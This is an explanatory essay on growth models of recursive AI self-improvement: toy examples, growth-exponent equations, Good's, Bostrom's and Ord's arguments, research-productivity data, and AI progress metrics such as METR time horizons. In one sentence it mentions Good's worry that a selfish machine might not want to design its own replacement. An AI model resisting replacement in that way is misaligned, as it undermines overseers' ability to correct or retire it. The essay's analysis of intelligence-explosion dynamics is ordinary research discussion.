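# Linear and exponential improvement: self-modifying systems compared with human-directed engineering

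## What changes when a system improves its own means of improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system helps build a better AI system, which then does more of the work of building the next one, or does it better. The idea is about sixty years old, but for most of that time people chose, made and checked every change to AI systems. Improvement is human-directed engineering as long as people do this work, however good their tools are. A self-modifying system changes its own code, its training or its successor, so its output becomes part of its means of improvement. A common view, that engineers produce steady, linear gains and self-modifying systems produce exponential ones, is at best half right.

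### A workshop that sharpens blades

In a hypothetical workshop that sharpens blades in rounds, the quality of the sharpening tool determines how many units of sharpness each round adds. If the tool never changes and each round adds 10 units, the total added after n rounds is 10n, so sharpness grows linearly.

Suppose instead that the tool itself improves by one unit after every round. The gains are then 10, 11, 12 and so on, and the total after n rounds is 10n + n(n − 1)/2. This growth is quadratic, because for large n the total rises roughly with n². If the tool improves by 10% after every round, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1, 13.31 and so on, the total is 100 × (1.1ⁿ − 1), and the growth is exponential.

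| The tool | Gains | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 10, 10, 10 … | 100 | 500 |
| Gains 1 unit a round | 10, 11, 12 … | 145 | 1,725 |
| Gains 10% a round | 10, 11, 12.1 … | about 159 | about 11,640 |

After ten rounds, the quadratic and exponential totals differ by only about a tenth, and someone measuring sharpness a little carelessly could not tell the two workshops apart. By round 50, the exponential total is nearly seven times the quadratic one. The 10% workshop adds about 1,067 units in that round, compared with 59 for the one-unit workshop.

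Both of these workshops improve their means of improvement, but only one grows exponentially. Improving the tool makes the total curve upward, but growth is exponential only if the upgrades grow in proportion to the tool, so a tool twice as good must receive upgrades twice as large. This could happen, for example, if the workshop uses the tool to improve the tool itself. If an outside toolmaker supplies the same upgrade every round, the total follows the quadratic curve.

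The distinction is easy to miss. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, contrasts an agent that improves itself, which makes linear gains, with one that improves its ability to improve itself, which gains exponentially more from each step. The one-unit workshop is a counterexample because its ability to improve blades rises every round, without end, but the resulting growth is still not exponential.

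A single improvement to the tool has even less effect. If the tool jumps from 10 units to 15 and then stays there, the line gets steeper but stays straight. *Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. It might speed itself up by 50% when run on its own code, but running it again would produce no further improvement.

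Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to popularise the term "recursive self-improvement", illustrated the same point with money in a follow-up essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). A man who earns $100,000 a year buys one bond that pays him $500 a year, and spends the $500. His cumulative earnings used to grow by $100,000 a year and now grow by $100,500. If he also buys a $100 bond every year at the same 5% interest, his yearly income rises by only $5 each year, the same pattern as in the one-unit workshop. His returns compound only when he reinvests a share of whatever he receives. If he has $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, his holdings grow by 4% a year.

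The essay also contains a useful test for whether a loop is strong, which is to give the man an unexpected $10,000 and see how his later earning power changes. It rises if he always invests half of any money he finds, but hardly changes if he buys $100 of bonds a year regardless. The test also works on the workshops. If each starts with a tool worth 20 units instead of 10, the one-unit workshop adds 10 more units in every round, but its tool still improves by one unit at a time. In the 10% workshop, the first upgrade is worth two units instead of one, and every later upgrade is also twice as large.

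### Good's argument, and the premise it needs

The classic argument for explosive growth comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers often omit this condition, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote it in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

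Strictly, the premises imply only one better machine. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that they leave it implicit that the process repeats, with each machine designing the next. Even if it does repeat, the premises don't determine how large each gain is. Successive gains of 10, 11 and 12 would satisfy them, but so would gains of 10, 5 and 2.5, which keep halving and never add up to 20. This is why Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to the word "unquestionably". In their models, the explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of something it needs.

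In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This is close to the rule of the 10% workshop. The thesis may be true of AI, or true over some range, but it is a claim about how hard the design problem is, so no definition of ultraintelligence can settle it.

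Yudkowsky distinguishes getting better at tasks from getting better at improving. A programmer who writes a chess program uses knowledge, problem-solving habits and, underlying both, a brain that natural selection built. A sufficiently advanced AI would write one in much the same way, except that human programmers, not natural selection, built its mind. In either case, the result is a chess program, and whoever wrote it thinks no better than before. But if the AI designs a better method of storing and retrieving memories, and its own memory runs on the old method, it can install the new one in itself. It then brings a better memory to every later task, including the next redesign.

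Yudkowsky thought that human history contained nothing like this. People invented farming and then science, and each made further discoveries easier, but their brains stayed roughly the same. The economist Robin Hanson replied that one kind of growth had opened up new channels of growth before, and that the question was how similar those occasions were to an AI changing its own architecture. I think most readers would still accept Yudkowsky's distinction between rewriting the thing that does the thinking and adding to what it knows, but we can't infer the size of the effect from it. A better memory might make the next redesign 10% easier, make it easier by a fixed amount, or leave no further redesigns to make.

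### One term for many things

By 2026 people were using "recursive self-improvement" for almost any involvement of AI in AI development. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to early signs that AI was helping speed up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A month later Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserved the term for a system that fully autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and stated that the company had not reached that point. Clark then split the term in his newsletter. Cunningham records the "maximalist" version as the autonomous successor and the "prosaic" version as a compounding speedup in AI labs' productivity.

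Some of this is loose talk, but people are also disagreeing about different questions under one name.

Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, argues that Yudkowsky used the term for a running AI that rewrites its own algorithm, not for AI systems that do AI research in place of people. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, calls the replacement of human researchers "easy" and self-rewriting "hard". In the hard kind, the new version keeps the same memories and goals but runs more efficiently. The distinction is older than the term, since Good (1962) worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. It matters less for the growth curve than one might think, because a successor that does the next round of research completes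 the feedback loop just as well as a rewritten original.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that sorts systems by what their self-modification achieves. The lowest level is self-modification that need not improve anything, as when a computer virus alters its own code to escape detection. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method, while strong recursive self-improvement raises the ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues put virtually all current self-improving language models in the weak category.

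People also disagree about how strong the feedback must be to count as recursive self-improvement. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk among those who count any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. Hanson raised this problem in 2008, when he wrote that recursion could be defined as accelerating growth or as a loop of factors that each encourage the next, but that such a loop need not accelerate. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that with poor enough returns, a process that feeds back into itself could run slower than the original.

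Cunningham and colleagues gave up on the term for technical purposes, noting that in its loosest sense it fits almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. They ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning whether AI systems are enough to make AI progress speed up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power. They rightly separate this from automation, as the workshop shows. A workshop with no people in it still produces a straight line if its tool never changes, while one where people do everything by hand produces an exponential if each better tool lets them make a proportionately better one. Evidence about how much of the work machines do is therefore often only weak evidence about how the gains feed back.

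It still helps to order the cases by who does the work. Ord uses the term "very inclusively", covering everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. Human-directed engineering is at one end. Anthropic reports that its people wrote all the code until 2023, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, then used agents that edit whole files, and by mid-2026 used agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. People no longer had to supply the method, but they still set the goals and made most of the decisions about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. At the other end is full self-modification, where the system does these things too and people neither choose the changes nor check them. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, stresses that this last step is demanding because some automatic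 signal has to replace human judgement about what counts as better.

AI-assisted coding belongs on the range only if its feedback loop is strong enough to have a noticeable effect. In 2008 a commenter told Yudkowsky that chip design was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers machines ten years older or newer would change the eighteen months between doublings by about a month. Another commenter thought this was badly wrong, because nobody could simulate a 2008 chip on 1998 hardware. Neither had measurements, but Yudkowsky's contrast between engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them is a fair description of the two ends of the range.

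### What goes into AI progress

In place of a sharpening tool, an AI lab has several inputs, and they do not all improve together.

Research labour is the work of having ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. People used to do all of this work, but AI agents now do part of it, and they need chips to run.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and a lab gets more by buying or renting chips and finding the electricity to run them.

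Software efficiency measures how much capability a lab gets out of a given amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues define it by the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so efficiency doubles when a new method reaches the same level with half the compute. By one simple measure, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a lab with four times the chips and three times the efficiency has twelve times the effective compute. In most models of the loop, software efficiency is also the capability level A, the quantity that improves.

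Gains in software efficiency feed back most directly into a system's ability to improve itself. In Ord's simple account, the amount of AI research labour is the compute available for running AI researchers multiplied by their efficiency. Suppose a lab has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers, and they find a way to run the same researchers on half the compute. The lab can now run 2,000 on the same chips, and all of them can look for the next saving. Ord adds that this is strictly an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since the lab gets more researchers but not cleverer ones. A real lab could pursue both more researchers and cleverer ones.

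Compute for experiments is the input most easily overlooked. Researchers usually have to train models to find out whether a new training method works. Those test runs occupy chips that could otherwise train the next flagship model or run more AI researchers. In the example, the 2,000 researchers share the experimental compute that 1,000 had before, so each has half as much. Efficiency gains may ease this shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs, but only where a smaller experiment gives the same answer as a large one. Cunningham and colleagues list experimental compute among the possible bottlenecks, inputs whose scarcity limits what a lab gains from having more of the others. Their list also includes human labour, training compute, the compute that runs the AI researchers, and data. Software research cannot produce chips, though a richer lab can buy more of them.

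## When is growth linear, exponential or faster than exponential?

The three workshops followed different curves because in each one the next gain depended differently on the gains so far. Most mathematical models of recursive self-improvement express this dependence in one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the capability level and t is time in years. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A is rising, and k is that speed when A equals 1. The growth exponent, p, determines how the speed changes as A rises, because doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p. If p is 0, the speed stays the same however large A gets. If p is 0.5, doubling A raises the speed by about 41%. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and if p is 1.5, it nearly triples the speed.

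The workshop whose tool never changes has an exponent of 0, and the 10% workshop has an exponent of 1. The one-unit workshop has an exponent of about 0.5, because its total grows quadratically and its gain per round therefore grows with the square root of that total.

### Solving the equation

To solve the equation, put everything that contains A on one side, which gives dA/A^p = k dt. Adding up both sides from the start, when A is 1, gives (A^(1−p) − 1)/(1 − p) = kt for any p other than 1, and therefore

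A = (1 + (1 − p)kt)^(1/(1−p))

The shape of this curve depends on p:

- If p = 0, then A = 1 + kt, a straight line.
- If p is between 0 and 1, A grows as a power of time. With p = 0.5 it is (1 + kt/2)², which is quadratic, and with p = 0.9 it grows as the tenth power.
- If p = 1, the formula would divide by zero, but adding up dA/A gives the natural logarithm of A. So log A = kt, and A = e^(kt), an exponential.
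- If p is above 1, then 1 − p is negative and the formula becomes A = 1/(1 − (p − 1)kt)^(1/(p−1)). The denominator shrinks as time passes and reaches zero when t = 1/((p − 1)k). At that moment A is infinite.

Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and growth towards one under this equation is hyperbolic. (An exponent below 0 is also possible. Progress then slows down as A rises, and with p = −1 it follows the square root of time.)

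Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) generalize the last result in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. If a system starts at A₀ and always improves at least as fast as kA^p, with p above 1, it reaches infinity no later than time A₀^(1−p)/((p − 1)k). If p is 1 or less and k stays bounded, it never does.

The table shows four systems with k = 0.5 a year, all starting at A = 1.

| Years | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
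|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 6.0 | 12.3 | 148 | – |

Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. When growth is linear, the first doubling takes two years, the second four and the third eight. When it is exponential, every doubling takes about 1.39 years. With p = 1.5, the first four doublings take 1.17, 0.83, 0.59 and 0.41 years, each about 71% as long as the last. A reaches infinity by year four because the times for infinitely many such doublings add up to exactly four years.

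When p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This is the fastest of three cases in the course notes *cs 2881r week 6 recursive self improvement*. The other two are linear and exponential growth.

If p is only slightly above 1, A takes a long time to reach infinity. With k = 0.5, it takes 2,000 years when p = 1.001, and it never happens when p = 0.999. After 20 years, both curves are still within about 5% of the pure exponential, which has reached about 22,000. Over a few decades, then, how far p is from 1 matters more than whether it is above or below 1.

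### Why early data can hardly tell the curves apart

After six months, the linear system is at 1.25 and the one that becomes infinite after four years is at 1.31, a difference of less than 5%. After one year, they are at 1.50 and 1.78. The gap is small at first because all four curves start at the same value and grow at the same initial rate. For small t, each is approximately 1 + kt + p(kt)²/2, so the exponent p first appears in the third term, which is initially very small.

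An observer doesn't know k either, which makes the problem harder. Suppose someone measures A at 1 today and 1.65 a year later. A straight line with k = 0.65, an exponential with k = 0.50 and a curve with p = 1.5 and k = 0.44 all fit both measurements. A third measurement halfway through the year would have to be precise enough to distinguish 1.33, 1.28 and 1.26. After three years the same curves are at about 3, 4.5 and 9, and the last one reaches infinity after about four and a half years.

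Whether growth is linear or exponential also depends on what one measures. Chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, as Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A program that gains 50 Elo points a year therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent by about 33% each year, which is exponential growth.

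Taking a logarithm can't remove a singularity, though. If A goes to infinity in year four, so does its logarithm. Ord therefore thinks the choice between a measure and its logarithm matters a good deal for whether growth looks exponential, but hardly at all for whether it is heading to infinity.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

The exponent p lumps together two things that one might want to keep apart: how much effort goes into improving a system, and how hard the system is to improve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*, his model is

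rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit.

At first, nearly all the optimisation power comes from people. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point where the system itself starts to supply most of it. The notes give Google, whose staff use its search engine, as an example of how far away this can be. If they spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, and a new version makes searching 10% faster, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback has almost no effect until the company's products do most of its work.

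Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise steeply around and after the crossover, and thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He concluded that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would more likely take minutes, days, months or a few years than decades. He expected low recalcitrance because one last insight might make everything else work, a new AI could quickly read what humanity has written, and its owners could buy it more hardware. In the discussion under the notes, a critic replied that developers would probably have used up the reading and the hardware on the way to human-level AI, and that both were one-off gains anyway. The second point matters more for the growth curve, because a one-off fall in recalcitrance, like a single improvement to the workshop's tool, raises k but leaves p unchanged.

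The equation is also true by definition, as stated in the notes, so it can't predict anything by itself. Some pattern of recalcitrance will fit any curve a system follows. As Benthall (2017) complains in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance. The equation does focus the argument on how recalcitrance changes as the system gets better.

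Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, works through the possibilities. He assumes that the crossover is long past, so that the optimisation power is simply the system's own intelligence, I. There are then three basic cases:

- Recalcitrance is constant. The rate of improvement is proportional to I, and growth is exponential.
- Recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. The rate is proportional to I², and there is a singularity.
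- Recalcitrance rises in proportion to I. The system applies twice the effort to a problem that is twice as hard, the two cancel, and the rate is constant.

In the third case, growth is linear even though the system does all of its own improvement and gets better at it without limit. In general, if recalcitrance rises as I^q, the growth exponent is 1 − q.

Benthall also finds linear growth, but without assuming that people have dropped out. He models optimisation power as a fixed outside contribution plus a share that grows with I, and recalcitrance as a fixed amount plus a share that also grows with I. Suppose optimisation power is I + 10 and recalcitrance is 0.5I + 20. The system gains 0.5 units a year at I = 0, about 1.6 at I = 100 and about 1.9 at I = 1,000, but never more than 2. By I = 1,000 it supplies 99% of the optimisation power. Someone who watched only the early part would see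 progress speed up more than threefold as the machine took over the work, and might well conclude that an explosion had begun.

Benthall argues that recalcitrance would rise because a system will make the easiest improvements first and then have to search longer for each of the rest. He also writes that Bostrom doesn't mention this possibility, which seems a little unfair. According to the notes, Bostrom expected diminishing returns from using drugs and public health to raise human intelligence, and eventually from improving emulated brains, but he thought AI was likely to be different for long enough.

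In another toy model, a small change in one assumption turns exponential growth into linear growth. Research accumulates at a rate equal to the system's current intelligence, and intelligence depends on the total research so far. Growth is exponential if intelligence is proportional to total research, but linear if intelligence is only the square root of total research, so that doubling intelligence takes four times the research. The linear case is Hoffman's third case again, because the research needed for each further unit of intelligence rises in proportion to the intelligence already reached.

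If intelligence is the research total raised to the power s, the growth exponent p is 2 − 1/s. A power of 2/3 gives p = 0.5 and quadratic growth. A power of 1/3 gives p = −1, and progress slows down even though the system does research faster and faster. If intelligence is only the logarithm of the research total, it is still below 17 after a million time steps and takes several hundred billion to reach 30. In this model, growth can't be exponential if intelligence rises less than proportionally with the research total, so one could read the model as a strong argument against an intelligence explosion.

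However, the argument assumes that proportional returns are the best case, which is natural if each discovery adds a fixed amount. Many discoveries in computing instead save a percentage. If every discovery makes the system 10% better, then about seven of them double its intelligence, however intelligent it already is. Since a system that is twice as intelligent also makes discoveries twice as fast, each doubling takes half as long as the last, which corresponds to p = 2 and leads to a singularity. The exponent has to come from measurements, because the mathematics alone can't determine whether discoveries add fixed amounts or percentages, or how quickly the percentages shrink as the good ideas run out.

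### Growth between exponential and singular

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this follows only from using a power of A, and that with other formulas growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time.

His main example is dA/dt = A log A. The percentage growth rate is proportional to log A, so it rises without limit as A grows, and A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A grows slowly enough that A remains finite at all times. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), a double exponential. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A is about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four.

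The doubling times again show why. The first doubling takes 0.69 years, and the next ones take 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22. They shrink towards zero, as they do with p = 1.5, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. The first thousand doublings take nearly seven years and the first million nearly fourteen, and the total time grows without limit as the number of doublings increases.

If A grows at speed f(A), a small increase dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity shows whether A reaches infinity in finite time. If the total is finite, there is a singularity after that many years. The total is infinite for f(A) = A log A, but finite for A(log A)² and even for A(log A)^1.01.

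So the gap is narrow, at least in models where improvement is continuous. Ord describes one way a real system might fall within it. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another's work. Their combined effect is then proportional to A log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured the same formula in 2003, partly because it avoids infinity. But Ord concedes that the system could easily fall outside the gap if researchers duplicate one another's work or ideas become harder to find. He thinks this intermediate growth is much more likely once a model allows for the time each round of improvement takes.

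Growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. Suppose that an AI lab's main measure of capability, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Under the power-law equation, this faster-than-exponential growth would mean that a singularity is coming. But if the monthly rate just keeps rising by ten points, A follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and is finite on every future date. Even exact measurements over some range of A could not settle whether a singularity is coming, because the test adds up the times for all the steps, including those that nobody has taken yet. Ord would still count it as some evidence for an explosion if doubling A more than doubled the speed. It is evidence, but only about the measured range.

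### When an equation reaches infinity

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real capability to become infinite. If an equation has a singularity at some date, it must stop describing the system by that date, because a factor it leaves out has become dominant.

The term missing from a growth model is often one that slows growth but is too small to notice at first. Ord's example is logistic growth, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, which levels off at A = K. If K is 1,000, the second term reduces growth by 1% when A is 10 and by half when A is 500. A similar term could stop a curve that would otherwise go to infinity.

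The equation can still be a good model for most purposes before that date. In the table, the curve with p = 1.5 passes 10,000 about two weeks before the end of year four. If a ceiling stopped growth there, the equation would have been roughly right for nearly four years, during which capability grew ten-thousandfold, and wrong only for the last two weeks.

Some measures can go to infinity harmlessly. If a system goes from one mistake in every 100 tasks to none, the average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen from 99% to 100%. Ord thinks that the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, a popular measure of progress, behaves somewhat like this. The course notes suggest using task length to measure intelligence, so a singularity in their third case might mean only that the system had stopped failing at a certain kind of task.

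The best-known singularity of this sort comes from a curve that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted in 1960 to nearly 2,000 years of world population estimates. The curve had an exponent of about 2, in the terms used here, and reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, three weeks ago. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of day was a joke. 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

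The equation predicted world population well for about three decades, until around 1993. Its error then grew quickly, and for the start of 2020 it gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the real number. In the equation, a larger population always grows by a larger percentage. Cohen attributes the failure to people choosing to have fewer children. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster never believed in the singularity and expected social, biological or ecological limits to take effect first.

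Longer-run data show that the exponent was not constant before 1960 either. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko uses estimates going back to 10,000 BCE and finds that population grew exponentially at first, then gradually faster. Growth became hyperbolic only around 1700, and extending that part of the curve gives a singularity in 2030. Fitting the growth equation to the early millennia alone would have given an exponent of 1, which implies no singularity.

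## Is human-directed engineering really linear?

Engineers who improve a technology from outside have often improved it exponentially. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and the number on a leading chip then doubled roughly every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. If engineers had instead added 2,300 transistors every two years, a chip in 2014 would have had about 50,000, rather than the several billion on the largest chips that year.

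Keeping this up took more and more research. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much more in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the percentage growth of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. To estimate that number for chips, they divided the total yearly research spending of Intel and other chip firms by the average wage of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, so it also reflects spending on laboratories and computers.

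From 1971 to 2014, chip density grew at a steady 35% a year (compounded continuously, so it doubled every two years), while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Each researcher therefore produced about an eighteenth as much percentage growth in 2014 as in 1971, which means research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year. Measured in transistors instead of percentage growth, each researcher's output rose well over 100,000-fold.

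These figures allow a rough estimate of how much density would have grown if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level. Density grew about five times as fast as research productivity fell, so each doubling of density reduced research productivity by about 13%. With a constant number of researchers, that corresponds to the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with p at about 0.8. Density would have risen with roughly the fifth power of time, increasing about a thousandfold by 2014, compared with about twentyfold under linear growth and an actual increase of about three millionfold. The estimate assumes that 18 times as many researchers make progress 18 times as fast. If they partly duplicate one another's work, the 1971 workforce would have done somewhat better.

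Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in every area they studied. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. They calculate that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate. Repeating the chip calculation for the whole economy gives an exponent of about −2, so yearly gains would have shrunk if research effort had stayed fixed.

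None of these engineers worked with fixed tools, either. Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies arguably have feedback loops. Since the early 1960s, programmers have used compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, to build better compilers. Intel's engineers laid out their 2,300 transistors by hand, but a leading AI chip now has more than 100 billion. Placing one every second would take over 3,000 years, so design software running on older chips places them.

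The numbers for chips therefore already include the feedback loop in which better chips improve design tools, which in turn improve chips. Even with that help, the industry needed 18 times the research effort. The exponent of 0.8 also includes the help from better tools, which offset some of the growing difficulty of the work.

### How fast AI software is improving

AI software is improving faster than chips did. The training compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which means software efficiency has doubled about every nine months. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that it doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Both estimates rest on how well models predict text, so they largely miss improvements in the later training that teaches models to reason and use tools.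 Cunningham and colleagues list the rate of progress inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns.

Here too, the inputs have grown exponentially. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Like Moore's law for chips, the efficiency figures don't show what would have happened on a constant budget.

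The price of a given level of performance has fallen faster still. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. The cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye estimate that the overall decline was four times the pace of DNA sequencing and six times that of computing hardware.

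The price of reaching a given score falls more slowly over time. It falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

Prices therefore reflect profit margins and cheaper chips as well as better software. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year in total, and attributes about a threefold fall to software after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. The threefold figure is close to the estimates from training compute, and is probably a better guide to software progress than the 13-fold figure.

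Other price estimates vary widely. An older analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that prices adjusted for quality only about halved in a year, and that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use many more tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for. Zhu's estimate is fragile, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the annual rate by two thirds. But the finding about tasks seems right, because customers who keep moving to models that reason for longer may save nothing, even though last year's performance now costs far less.

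### A straight line on one scale, an exponential on another

Whether progress looks linear can depend entirely on the choice of scale, as with chess programs. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so a program that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year has this record, ignoring draws:

| Years | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
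| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

In chess, the rating rises in a straight line, the odds of winning rise exponentially, and the share of games won flattens out. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord complains about papers that contrast chess, where progress is supposedly only linear, with faster-moving fields. He thinks it is unclear which description of chess progress is better.

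Two popular measures of general AI progress differ in much the same way. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Its statistical model assigns each AI model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the gap between the two determines the expected score, much as a gap in Elo ratings does. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The top score has risen almost linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models before that.

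METR gives each model a large set of tasks that people have also done, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is the model's time horizon, with length measured by how long a task takes a skilled person. METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. After METR revised the tasks, the horizon doubled every three to four months for models from 2024 and 2025, which the forum post *METR Time Horizons* translates into about tenfold a year.

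The ECI is rising linearly and the time horizon exponentially, but the two measures agree quite well. A doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a little over four ECI points at the recent rates and about three and a half at the older rates, so the ECI behaves roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon. In the growth equation, the same progress has an exponent of 0 on the ECI and 1 on the time horizon, so neither exponent is meaningful without its scale.

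Both measures kept rising in late 2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still following an exponential. The website Globaia gives Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI score of 174 in November. That score isn't directly comparable with the September trend, because GPT-4 scores 122 in the same chart and 126 in Epoch AI's September data.

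The growth rate of the time horizon is more trustworthy than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. This is because an error that doubles every horizon shifts the line on a logarithmic chart upwards without changing its slope. An error that grew with task difficulty would change the slope, for instance if METR's strongest human testers tended to get the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check for this.

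### What survives a change of scale

Some conclusions hold on any reasonable scale. If better models always get higher numbers, the order of the models stays the same, and so does the date when one overtakes another or matches a particular human expert. A sudden change of pace also remains visible, because smoothly stretching a chart can't straighten a kink. A gradual upward bend depends more on the scale. Growth that is faster than exponential on one scale can be exponential on another. For example, the logarithm of a double exponential is a plain exponential.

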